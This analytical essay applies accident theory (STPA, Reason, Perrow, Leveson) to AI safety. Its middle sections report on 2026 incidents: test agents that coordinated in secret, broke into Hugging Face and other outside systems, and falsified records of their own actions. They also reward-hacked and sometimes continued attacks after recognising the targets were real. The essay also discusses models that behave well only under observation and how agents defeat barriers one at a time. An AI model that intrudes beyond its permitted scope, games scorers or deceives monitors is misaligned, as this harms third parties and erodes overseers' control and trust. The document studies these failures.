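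The practitioners described their existing procedures as disjointed and inconsistent, and Rismani and colleagues concluded that either method could give them a useful structure. They also found serious obstacles, chiefly the industry's pace. A hazard analysis takes time, and a team that changes its product every few weeks would have to keep repeating it. The interviews are good evidence about working conditions but weaker evidence about the methods, because the practitioners were giving first reactions and most had not used the methods on a real product.

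A second study by Rismani and colleagues, *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), went further and applied both methods to software that generates images from text. It covered three stages: preparing the data, connecting the image model to other models, and use by customers. Many of the hazards it found lay in the connections between models, between the product and its users, or between teams of developers. Evaluating the image model alone would not have revealed these hazards. Many also fall outside the 2016 agenda, since none of its five problems concerns poor communication between teams.

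In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied STPA to frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models. He took his scenario from other researchers' sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Their sketch concerned an imaginary AI agent that works inside the company that built it and might smuggle out secret information. Mylius mapped the controllers and feedback loops, derived a list of unsafe control actions, and traced some of them back to possible causes.

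He reports that the method found causes that a less structured analysis might miss. That is plausible, because STPA requires the analyst to examine every control action, including dull ones nobody would think of in a discussion. He recommends it as a supplement to the safeguards companies already use, such as tests for dangerous abilities and plans for emergencies. He also expects language models to do part of the analysis, which might answer the complaint about speed in Rismani's interviews. Using them would add a new risk if the model helping with the analysis had the same blind spots as the model under study.

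*Beyond the ML Model* and Mylius's analysis each produced a list of hazards. A longer list is useful only if some of the extra hazards are real and someone acts on them. To test whether STPA finds more real hazards, researchers could give the same AI product to two teams with equal time, one using STPA and the other using its company's normal method. Both teams would list hazards before the product goes on sale, and researchers would compare the lists with incident reports after a year of use. If the STPA team had predicted more of what went wrong, companies would have a reason to accept the delay from using STPA; otherwise, they could spend the time on better tests of the model.

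## The AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for much of the AI industry. Within weeks it emerged that models from Anthropic and Meta had also broken into outside organizations' systems during tests. Unlike the boat race, these incidents had victims, and each vocabulary can be checked against published investigations.

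### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tests that measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. To pass a test, an agent must use one specified flaw in a target program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment.

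Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found one another on a message board they had improvised inside a shared internal service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

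Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve with the specified flaw. They soon found a shortcut to the flags, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that a second check of their transcripts would disqualify them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and less to steal answers. The two motives overlapped. An AI model labeled 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely. OpenAI writes more simply in its technical report that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online. The agents had no need to break in, because OpenAI had never set up the second check and they could have passed by handing in the flags they already had.

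The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as out of bounds. It shows little sign that they wanted to do damage, and Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alarm went off about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and that OpenAI realized it was the attacker. This was on 20 July, nine days after the agents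 first got into Hugging Face's servers.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes break-ins at three organizations, the earliest in April. In each case Anthropic had told its model, Claude, that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment, had left the internet open. While searching for its fictional target, Claude found real systems and broke into them using basic methods.

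The three versions of Claude involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognized that the targets were real but continued. Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be a real attack if it were on the real internet, but then concluded again that it was in a simulation. It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic sees a hopeful pattern because the newest model behaved best, but concedes that three uncontrolled cases cannot establish one.

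The company considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the model. This reading suits the company's interests, since it sells the model, and the four Opus runs are evidence against it. But the reading has some support, because people had left the connection open and told the model that it was closed.

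Anthropic found six such runs among the 141,006 it reviewed. In Tempe, ten random stills from the film would almost certainly have exposed the inattentive operator. Someone who read 1,000 of Anthropic's transcripts at random would have had little chance of finding even one of the six:

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{6}{141{,}006}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.04.$$

Spot checks therefore could not replace an alarm that goes off whenever a sealed test reaches the internet. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything either.

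### One contractor, several companies

Irregular worked for other laboratories too. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI reached the internet and compromised outside organizations during tests with the firm. A case at Google also involved Irregular. The laboratories blamed a "misconfiguration". Irregular stressed that no model had escaped from a sealed environment, and said that it had no unresolved issues. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI said its incident with Irregular was separate from the Hugging Face attack.

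The contractor is not a shared cause in Reason's sense, because he was concerned with several barriers that protect the same thing, and the three laboratories are like separate plants. Suppose each laboratory has a 5% chance a year of running a test that is open to the internet by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, all three laboratories have one in the same year with probability $0.05^3$, or about 1 in 8,000. If one contractor makes the mistake for all of them, the probability is 5%. The average number of open tests is 0.15 a year in both cases. Sharing a contractor makes the failures happen together, but it also means that one repair fixes all of them.

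Reason's idea applies better inside Anthropic. The company had three defences: the sealed environment, the instructions to the model, and the people who might have watched the runs. Its false belief that the environment was sealed weakened all three. Because of that belief, the company ran the tests without its usual safeguards and told Claude that there was no internet access. The belief probably also made live monitoring look unnecessary.

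The public record doesn't show whether the laboratories had the same misconfiguration or several similar ones. Anthropic does not explain which party misunderstood the other. Irregular was still running its own investigation when Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) appeared. A shared cause is a reasonable suspicion until someone publishes how Irregular and its clients divided the job of checking the connection.

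### The incidents as reward hacking

OpenAI explains the Hugging Face attack as reward hacking, the problem that Amodei and colleagues had described ten years earlier, and cites evidence from training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. In other exercises, agents earned rewards by probing parts of the system that they were not supposed to use. OpenAI reviewed past training runs and found that both kinds of behaviour became more common as training continued.

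The impossible tasks gave agents a reason to cheat. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, yet 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Some unsolved tasks may merely be hard, but the pattern fits an agent that cheats when honest work gets it nowhere.

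Other parts of the 2016 vocabulary also fit. The harm to Hugging Face was a side effect, because the score did not depend on it. OpenAI also describes something like distributional shift. It says it had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and the improvised board took them outside the situations they had trained on.

The Anthropic cases fit less well. Claude was pursuing the flag more or less as Anthropic had asked. An engineer could call the task badly specified, because the prompt put no limits on where to look, but the larger mistake was a false statement about the environment. A better reward function would not have closed the connection.

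### The incidents as organizational accidents

Reward hacking explains why the agents looked for a way out, but not why they still had the opportunity in July, after people at OpenAI had seen similar behaviour in May.

| Date | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | None reported |
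| 27 June | Responders traced an alarm to ExploitGym agents and their message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agent traffic brought down the shared service, and responders found that somebody had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alarm reported unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

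Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed these signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI says more mildly that, with hindsight, some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". It admits that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant, although the responders of 27 June knew about the board. Turner would have recognized this as a case where someone had the information but the person who needed it did not.

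In its repair of 5 and 6 July, OpenAI treated the episode as a software flaw. It closed the holes it had found and reported one to the supplier, but restarted the tests with a model that had learned during training to look for such holes. The agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

OpenAI describes the attack as the product of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. This partly resembles the accidents Perrow described. He warned about parts with several functions, and the shared service delivered software but turned out to carry messages as well. But the confluence seems not to have been entirely unexpected, because OpenAI's staff had seen messages between agents since May and the company had deliberately trained its models to be persistent. Perrow's pure system accident involves no unheeded warnings, so this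 one looks more like the Kemeny Commission's account of Three Mile Island, where warnings had gone unheeded.

In Leveson's terms, several controllers had an incorrect model of the process. The agents believed there was a check that did not exist, Claude had a false description of its surroundings, and OpenAI's staff thought that rebuilding one service had restored the seal. The threat of a check may even have made matters worse by leading agents that already had their flags to look for ways to deceive it.

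The June decision may have looked more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight. OpenAI does not report how many similar alarms its staff received that month or how many were harmless, and no outsider has checked. OpenAI and the METR team agreed on seven questions, all about the models, their instructions, their behaviour and the test. The agreement left out the safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI's own response, whereas the NTSB's Tempe investigation covered the company as well as the car. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators state that, except where noted, this removed nothing important to their conclusions. As a result, the independent evidence is almost all about the agents, and OpenAI is the only source on its own conduct.

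A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* asked for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". METR has documented 44 incidents of agents misbehaving, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It similarly thinks outsiders should lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data. Even this proposal is mainly about why a model misbehaves, while an accident investigator would also ask for the on-call log of 27 June.

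### Four mechanisms from Challenger

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, make the organizational case for the whole industry. From Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 they take four mechanisms, and they argue that all four are at work in AI laboratories:

- Production pressure. Companies and countries compete, so a test that might delay a release counts as friction, and whoever wants to wait has to prove that waiting is necessary.
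- False assurance from past success. A model passes its tests and causes no disaster, and people take this as evidence that both the model and the tests are sound.
- Structural secrecy. Safety teams, product teams and executives work apart, so a warning may never reach the person who decides.
- Erosion of independent oversight. Laboratories write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies. Boeing's employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX in a similar way.

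The paper mentions the Hugging Face attack once, under false assurance, as a sign that models scheme more than people had realized, which is an odd use of it. OpenAI's report contains better evidence for structural secrecy, because it describes leaders who did not know about the message board. OpenAI's decision to restart on 7 July could be evidence of production pressure, but the reason for it is unknown.

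Barkett and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the analogy. Full evidence for Vaughan's theory emerges only after a disaster, so they can show only conditions that are consistent with drift, but also with organizations learning under difficulty. Engineers can measure an eroded O-ring, but it is often unclear whether a model's behaviour is an anomaly at all. AI laboratories also talk about these dangers far more than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. Finally, the paper treats companies and states as one kind of organization, though their incentives differ.

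It proposes a way to tell learning from drift. Researchers could collect the successive versions of each laboratory's safety policy and check what preceded each change. A laboratory that is learning should change its rules after new safety findings, while one that is drifting should loosen them after a competitor's move. A similar test could be applied to a single decision. If the staff on call on 27 June had seen message boards before and had come to regard them as harmless, that would be normalization of deviance, but if they had never seen one and misjudged it, it would be an ordinary mistake. OpenAI's report does not establish which of these happened.

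### Parts that search for gaps

Accident theorists usually assume that the holes in a system's defences line up by chance, in which case several mediocre barriers together make a good defence. Unlike the space shuttle Challenger's O-rings, an AI agent can search for the holes by trying one thing after another, remembering what worked and telling other agents.

Suppose, as in the earlier example of Reason's barriers, that there are four barriers and an attempt gets past each with probability 1 in 10. If every attempt has to pass all four at once, an intruder needs 10,000 attempts on average. If it can keep its place after each success, it needs about 10 attempts per barrier, and

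$$10 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 40$$

in total. Independence between the barriers, which was so valuable against chance, buys much less here. OpenAI draws the lesson that controls must overlap and be independent, since agents would then have to defeat all of them simultaneously. That holds only if the agents can't defeat them one at a time.

Having someone notice the failed attempts helps more. If one failed attempt in five leads a person to stop the run, the chance of getting past a barrier before being stopped is $0.1/(0.1 + 0.18) \approx 0.36$, and the chance of getting past all four is under 2%. The alarm alone does not stop a run, as happened on 27 June, when it went off and the run continued.

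Agents can also interfere with the evidence. A gauge at Three Mile Island misled the operators because of where the steam went, whereas agents at OpenAI worked on ways to falsify the record of their own actions to fool the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries, all of them small trials, in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. These statements are hard to reconcile, though they may refer to different logs. The investigators also had too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model had taken part in the attack.

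Accident theory partly applies here. The workers Rasmussen described also look for ways round the rules to save effort, and Leveson's method can treat an agent's false report as a feedback failure. But neither Rasmussen nor Leveson was thinking of a component that tries thousands of ways round a barrier in a weekend. Accident theory is still the better guide to the people who receive the alarms, but computer security is more useful for the barriers because it has always assumed an intelligent opponent.

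### The companies' remedies and safety cases

Both companies changed their organizations as well as their models. OpenAI shut down the research model, tightened its networks and is adding rewards that discourage misbehaviour in training. It also set up an automatic monitor that reads its models' reasoning and pages staff when it detects a problem. The staff on call must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A similar requirement followed from OpenAI's 2019 accident, when rewards were reversed overnight and nobody who was awake could stop the run. OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Like Uber's simulation after the Tempe crash, this is a company's own estimate about an event it already understood.

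Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began its review. It promised continuous monitoring and stricter checks on its contractors, and said it would approach the repairs as though it alone were responsible. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also reports organizational changes and a temporary halt in training.

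In September 2026 OpenAI also called for safety cases, a method from safety engineering. The operator of a dangerous installation claims, for example, that it is safe enough to run, divides that claim into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each. The operator has to show that the installation is safe, and a lack of evidence that it is dangerous is not enough. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

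A safety case for restarting ExploitGym on 7 July might have rested on three claims:

- An agent cannot reach the internet.
- If one does, somebody will find out within the hour.
- That person can stop the run and will do so.

The events of the previous six weeks were evidence against all three claims. Anyone required to write the claims down would have had to explain the advice of 27 June or change the rule that allowed it.

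A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, even though a safety case for the Nimrod had recently been completed. The official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had been flying for 30 years.

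## Why accident theory was seldom used

It is hard to establish why so few AI researchers drew on the study of accidents. In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases, a method that operators of British oil platforms had used for decades, and AI researchers could have borrowed it ten years earlier, along with much else from the field. Amodei and colleagues gave no reason for leaving the field out of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and two of them gave none in a 2021 follow-up, so any explanation has to be inferred from what people cited and whom they were writing for.

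Five explanations are plausible, and each should have left traces.

| Possible reason | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The authors wrote for machine learning researchers and wanted problems open to experiment | The same people borrow more from other fields when they write for other readers |
| There were few deployed systems and few organizations running them | Accident theory arrives first where automation is old, and spreads as failures accumulate |
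| Authors, funders and venues came from few disciplines | The people who use accident theory are outsiders |
| Many thought AI too new for existing methods | The people who stress novelty use accident theory least |
| Accident theory offered few predictions or tools | The parts with a definite procedure spread first |

### What people knew

Some of the 2016 authors may not have known the literature on accident theory. When Amodei described his reading to Baum, he did not mention anyone who studied accidents. But he and Steinhardt wrote the 2018 misuse report with Paul Scharre, who had already applied Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons.

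By 2021 two of the original six, Schulman and Steinhardt, were citing accident research themselves. With Hendrycks and Carlini, they wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which revised and expanded the list of concrete problems. It cited Leveson's main book and Dietterich's note on reliable organizations, named Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and Challenger as proof that safety engineering is difficult, and drew its research areas as slices of Swiss cheese.

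Despite this knowledge of accident theory, the 2021 agenda was almost entirely technical. It suggested that high-reliability organizations might one day run machine learning systems, then moved straight to what a programmer could build for them: an anomaly detector that misses few hazards and raises few false alarms. It cited Leveson's book only to support the point that important safety decisions come early in a project. People can cite a book without absorbing it, but ignorance of the field can't explain the agenda's technical focus. Whatever else kept accident theory at the margins in 2021 may have done so in 2016 too.

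### Writing for machine learning researchers

Hendrycks and colleagues grant that policy and governance will be integral to safety, but they concentrate on experimental work because "we expect most readers are technical ML researchers". This is the closest either paper comes to explaining the limited use of accident theory, and the reason applies only to the later paper.

Amodei and colleagues seem to have written for the same readers. They describe earlier work on accidents as a large and diverse literature "in the machine learning community" and hope this community will learn to anticipate the technical challenges ahead.

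If the choice of readers mattered, the same people should have borrowed more from other fields when they wrote for a different audience. The misuse report fits this prediction, since Amodei and Steinhardt co-wrote it partly for policymakers and it recommends a list of practices from computer security. The comparison is imperfect, because 24 other people also wrote the report, and computer security is much closer to machine learning than sociology is.

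Writing for machine learning readers did not rule out discussing safety engineering, as Varshney had done in January 2016. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also has a section on related efforts, where one line could have mentioned Perrow. That section includes futurists whose work is described there as more philosophical, and whose work offered few experiments a graduate student could run on a computer. The choice of readers explains why none of the five problems concerns working conditions such as night shifts, but not why a bibliography of 170 works includes no accident theorists.

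### Few accidents to study

In 2016 there were few AI accidents to investigate. The cleaning robot was imaginary, and most learning systems in daily use tagged photographs, recognized speech or recommended films. Amodei and colleagues thought that systems that only make recommendations typically have limited potential for harm, and they worried more about machines that would control industrial processes directly.

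If so, researchers should have used accident theory first in fields where automation was older, and they did. Scharre could draw on decades of automated air defence. Interest also grew as failures accumulated, as expected. But the number of people working on AI safety grew over the same years, so the use of almost any theory would probably have increased anyway.

There were some real accidents to study, including the flash crash, Google's mislabeled photos and the Tesla crash in Florida. Accident theory can also be applied where no accident has happened. Mylius later applied STPA to an AI agent that, like the cleaning robot, was hypothetical.

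Hendrycks and colleagues treat the lack of disasters as a reason to hurry. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense which estimated that about 75% of the most critical safety decisions come early in a system's development. The first designers of the internet did not have security in mind, and decades of patches have not made up for it. A common saying in aviation is that its regulations are written in blood, meaning that they follow fatal crashes, and such rules can only help prevent later ones. If this is right, hazard analysis is most useful in a field that has had few accidents so far.

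The lack of accidents is a fair explanation for the lack of case studies in 2016. By 2021 there had been plenty of accidents to study, including the crash in Tempe, which had a long official report, but most of the new agenda was still about models.

### A narrow set of disciplines

People mostly read what their colleagues read. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied how people in AI safety form their ideas by looking at the field's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that these people form one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Its founding ideas came from effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good), longtermism (which gives great weight to the far future) and the study of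 existential risk.

A computer science student might join a student group, read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, take a job building language models, and spend the evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. That student could become an expert on AI risk without ever hearing of the Kemeny Commission, which investigated the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

According to a harsher passage from the study, quoted in *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), the community has "converged around a narrow set of technical solutions" and ignores work from outside its disciplinary and ideological boundaries. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) gives a milder summary, that close-knit networks and shared jargon create a risk of monoculture.

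The study is weaker evidence about 2016, because the large donations it describes, from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, came in 2022. It also describes a community with several branches, and the 2016 paper came at least as much from ordinary machine learning. According to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), AI safety still had no conference of its own and met in workshops at the big AI conferences. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual community outside the universities. A sociologist who studied aircraft carriers would have been an outsider both in that community and at the AI conferences.

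The 2021 agenda contains a small example of how such boundaries work. Hendrycks and colleagues rate how neglected each problem is, so that newcomers can see where help is needed, and they base this rating largely on the number of papers at leading machine learning conferences. That count leaves out years of hospital research on how staff stop responding to alarms, although the agenda cites a review of it.

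People can leave a subject out without deciding to. The Edinburgh Futures Institute gives the example of car safety, where experts with narrow technical knowledge made wrong assumptions about male and female bodies and built cars in which women die at much higher rates than men.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend a wider definition of the field, which includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. A study of who has the authority to stop a training run at night would qualify. But they find this definition in tension with how researchers and organizations in the field talk about their work.

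Whether people used accident theory probably depended more on the books they had happened to come across than on their discipline or funder. Only some of those who used it came from outside machine learning. Scharre came from defence policy and Maas from law, but Varshney and Dietterich were machine learning researchers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were political scientists who called for more social science, yet they cited none of the main accident theorists. Hendrycks held a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a funder at the centre of the community, when he wrote the 2021 agenda. Two years later he and two co-authors wrote their chapter on organizational risks.

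### The belief that AI is too new

Reactors and shuttles may have seemed irrelevant because AI looked unprecedented. Kroll and colleagues think concern about AI safety often rests on the mistaken assumption that AI is a "completely novel or alien technology", so that people must reinvent safety from scratch. They give as examples a 2008 chapter by Yudkowsky, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues.

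The charge that the agenda wanted to start from scratch is about half right. Hendrycks and colleagues write that developers cannot rely "exclusively" on earlier hardware and software practices, which leaves room to rely on them in part. A few lines later, they say that one should expect software safety methods not to generalize to machine learning. But they also take the ideas of alarm fatigue, reliable organizations and layers of defence from safety research, and adapt a risk framework from the Department of Defense.

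Yudkowsky and Bostrom make a stronger claim about a different machine, one far more intelligent than its makers. Bostrom's point that its failure would leave no second attempt is a reason not to count on learning from accidents, but it doesn't cast doubt on what earlier accidents revealed about unanswered memos. Yudkowsky's chapter itself draws on nuclear history, using the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, to explain how much can depend on a small change near a threshold.

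Kroll and colleagues reject questions about hypothetical future inventions because such questions draw attention away from systems already in use. This is a view about priorities, so it does not really answer either man or refute Bostrom's worry.

Their title adapts Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the 1965 book on American cars, and "AUC" is a common measure of how well a classifier performs. The comparison is a good one, though their complaint is the reverse of Nader's. He complained that the car industry blamed drivers and roads and left out the car, whereas Kroll and colleagues complain that AI researchers study the model and leave out everyone around it.

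### How much of AI is new

The best argument that these systems are novel starts with how people build them. In an ordinary program, an engineer can look for the faulty instruction and change it. A neural network consists of learned numbers that nobody can read as instructions. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that short patches cannot rid a network of errors, and that the causes of its errors are hard to locate because it has no separate modules.

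A large model can also do things that nobody planned. GPT-3, an early large language model, became able to do arithmetic as its makers increased its size, although they had not trained it specifically for that. After one image generator was released, users discovered that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" (a video game tool) to their requests improved the pictures. Someone analysing a chemical plant begins with a list of what each valve can do, but nobody has a complete list of what a large model can do.

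The most serious difference is that a model might behave well only while people are watching. An experiment with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve, provides a modest precedent. The organisms evolved to detect when the experimenter was monitoring them and played dead until the monitoring ended.

Suppose a model does harm in 2% of the tasks that it takes to be real, and none in those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 99% of tests, the chance that 1,000 tests reveal nothing is

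$$(1 - 0.01 \times 0.02)^{1000} \approx 0.82.$$

If the system could not tell tests from real tasks, its chance of passing every test would be about two in a billion. A relief valve does not work better during inspections, so inspectors can learn from a thousand inspections how well it works in normal use. Volkswagen did sell cars that lowered their emissions during tests, but people at the company had designed them to do so, and an investigator could ask those people why.

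Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that methods developed for software will probably not carry over to machine learning, because methods developed for electromechanical hardware did not carry over to software. Their example is failure mode and effects analysis, a hardware method that helps little when a system fails even though every part works, as the Mars Polar Lander did.

But engineers built on earlier accident theory when software arrived. Leveson replaced the model of failing parts with one of control loops, but still asked what managers knew. Investigators' findings about organizations needed much less revision. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, killed and injured hospital patients. Kroll and colleagues attribute this partly to overconfidence in the design, which led operators and regulators to discount one incident after another. Vaughan described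 much the same pattern at NASA, where the fault was in a rubber ring rather than in software.

The precedent therefore suggests that engineers will need new methods for the model but can keep most of what they know about the people who run it. But a theory about tired operators and managers who dislike bad news may not apply if software does most of their work. After the attack on Hugging Face, both OpenAI's new monitoring and the outside investigation relied on software to read what the agents had written.

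### Ordinary surprises and ordinary controls

Kroll and colleagues reply that surprising behaviour is nothing new. On one space shuttle mission, a crack turned a diode, which lets current through in only one direction, into a capacitor, which stores charge. The shuttle's control modules then interpreted the same sensors differently. Such cases weaken the claim that surprising behaviour must be a sign of an alien new ability. They are less helpful for thinking about repair, because an engineer could find the crack.

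Their best example comes from the software industry. Google and other large internet companies keep complicated, constantly changing services running through what they call site reliability engineering. A team sets a target for how often its service must work, and treats the remainder as an error budget. If the target is 99.9%, the budget for a 30-day month is

$$0.001 \times 30 \times 24 \times 60 \approx 43 \text{ minutes.}$$

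After a 40-minute outage, the team can expect to postpone new features that might bring the service down again. Managers can often overrule this, but they must then justify it in a written review. Kroll and colleagues think the budget works mainly because managers commit to it before they know which launch it will delay. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for alarms is the same kind of commitment.

The standard book on the method came out in 2016. Its authors at Google had asked colleagues from safety-critical industries what made their old workplaces reliable. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had three authors at the same company that year. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not transfer completely. The method accepts some failure, and a company has its own reasons to keep its services running but may have much less reason to protect strangers from its tests.

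Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued more broadly against treating AI as novel in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to bring about large changes because organizations adopt new technology slowly, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They think safety need not depend on giving a machine exactly the right goals. Among other controls, they recommend fail-safes and circuit breakers from system safety, Leveson's field, and least privilege from computer security, which gives a program only the access its task requires.

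The events of July 2026 support the second half of this argument better than the first. Least privilege had an obvious use at OpenAI, where agents that were supposed to work alone could all write to one shared service. But slow adoption by customers protected nobody, because most of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model. Hugging Face was exposed to a laboratory's own tests, which the laboratory can change as quickly as it likes.

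### Whether the belief kept accident theory out

The belief that AI risk was new could have kept people from using accident theory, even if the belief was mistaken. If it did, the people who stressed novelty should have used the theory least.

| Work | On novelty | Use of accident research |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues (2016) | The problem "arises in almost any engineering discipline" | None of the main theorists |
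| Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) | Software safety methods will probably not carry over | Some, mostly as a source of technical problems |
| Shah and colleagues (2025) | Standard safety engineering can handle mistakes | They leave mistakes to that field |
| Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) | AI is a normal technology | Some, as a source of controls |
| Kroll and colleagues (2026) | Existing safety science applies | Extensive |

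The last two rows fit this expectation and the first three do not. Five hand-picked works are weak evidence, and people may hold a belief without writing it down. Steinhardt had argued in 2015 that AI might be harder to control than a bridge, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" adds that the common engineering problem may be particularly important in AI. But the 2016 paper tried to move away from exotic scenarios, so a belief that AI is novel is a more natural explanation for the followers of Bostrom and Yudkowsky than for this paper.

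### What a machine learning researcher could have done with it

Accident theory may also have offered machine learning researchers too little. Perrow's theory gives no accident rates, and it doesn't cover how to design a reward function that keeps a robot from breaking a vase.

The parts of accident theory with a definite procedure spread later than those without one, which suggests that a lack of tools was not the main obstacle. Scharre in 2016 and Maas in 2018 borrowed from Perrow, who offers no procedure, while the studies that carried out STPA on AI products came in 2023 and 2025. Essayists evidently didn't need a tool, but machine learning researchers did, which may be why Hendrycks and colleagues turned the idea of reliable organizations into a problem about anomaly detectors, whose errors one can count. Kroll and colleagues likewise think that technical remedies persist partly because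 they are easier to score.

Even researchers who favor applying Leveson's model to machine learning are unsure how well it will work, and they ask whether it needs changing for systems that developers specify through examples instead of written procedures. The difficulty depends on whether a constraint applies to the system around the model or to the model itself. An engineer can check the constraint "No agent in this test may reach the internet" without understanding the model's parameters. Checking "The model must not look for a way to cheat" requires the research on objectives and training that the 2016 paper asked for.

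Kroll and colleagues also admit that hardly anyone has tested whether popular safeguards, such as standard documents describing a dataset, make AI systems safer. One difficulty is that nobody can observe the accidents a safeguard prevented.

Some claims about organizations can still be tested by experiment. Psychologists have repeatedly appointed one member of a group to argue against the majority, and Kroll and colleagues report that this has little effect when the others see the dissent as a formality. A laboratory could use that result when setting up a release committee. A critic who lacked independence, access to the evidence and the power to delay the release would probably change very little.
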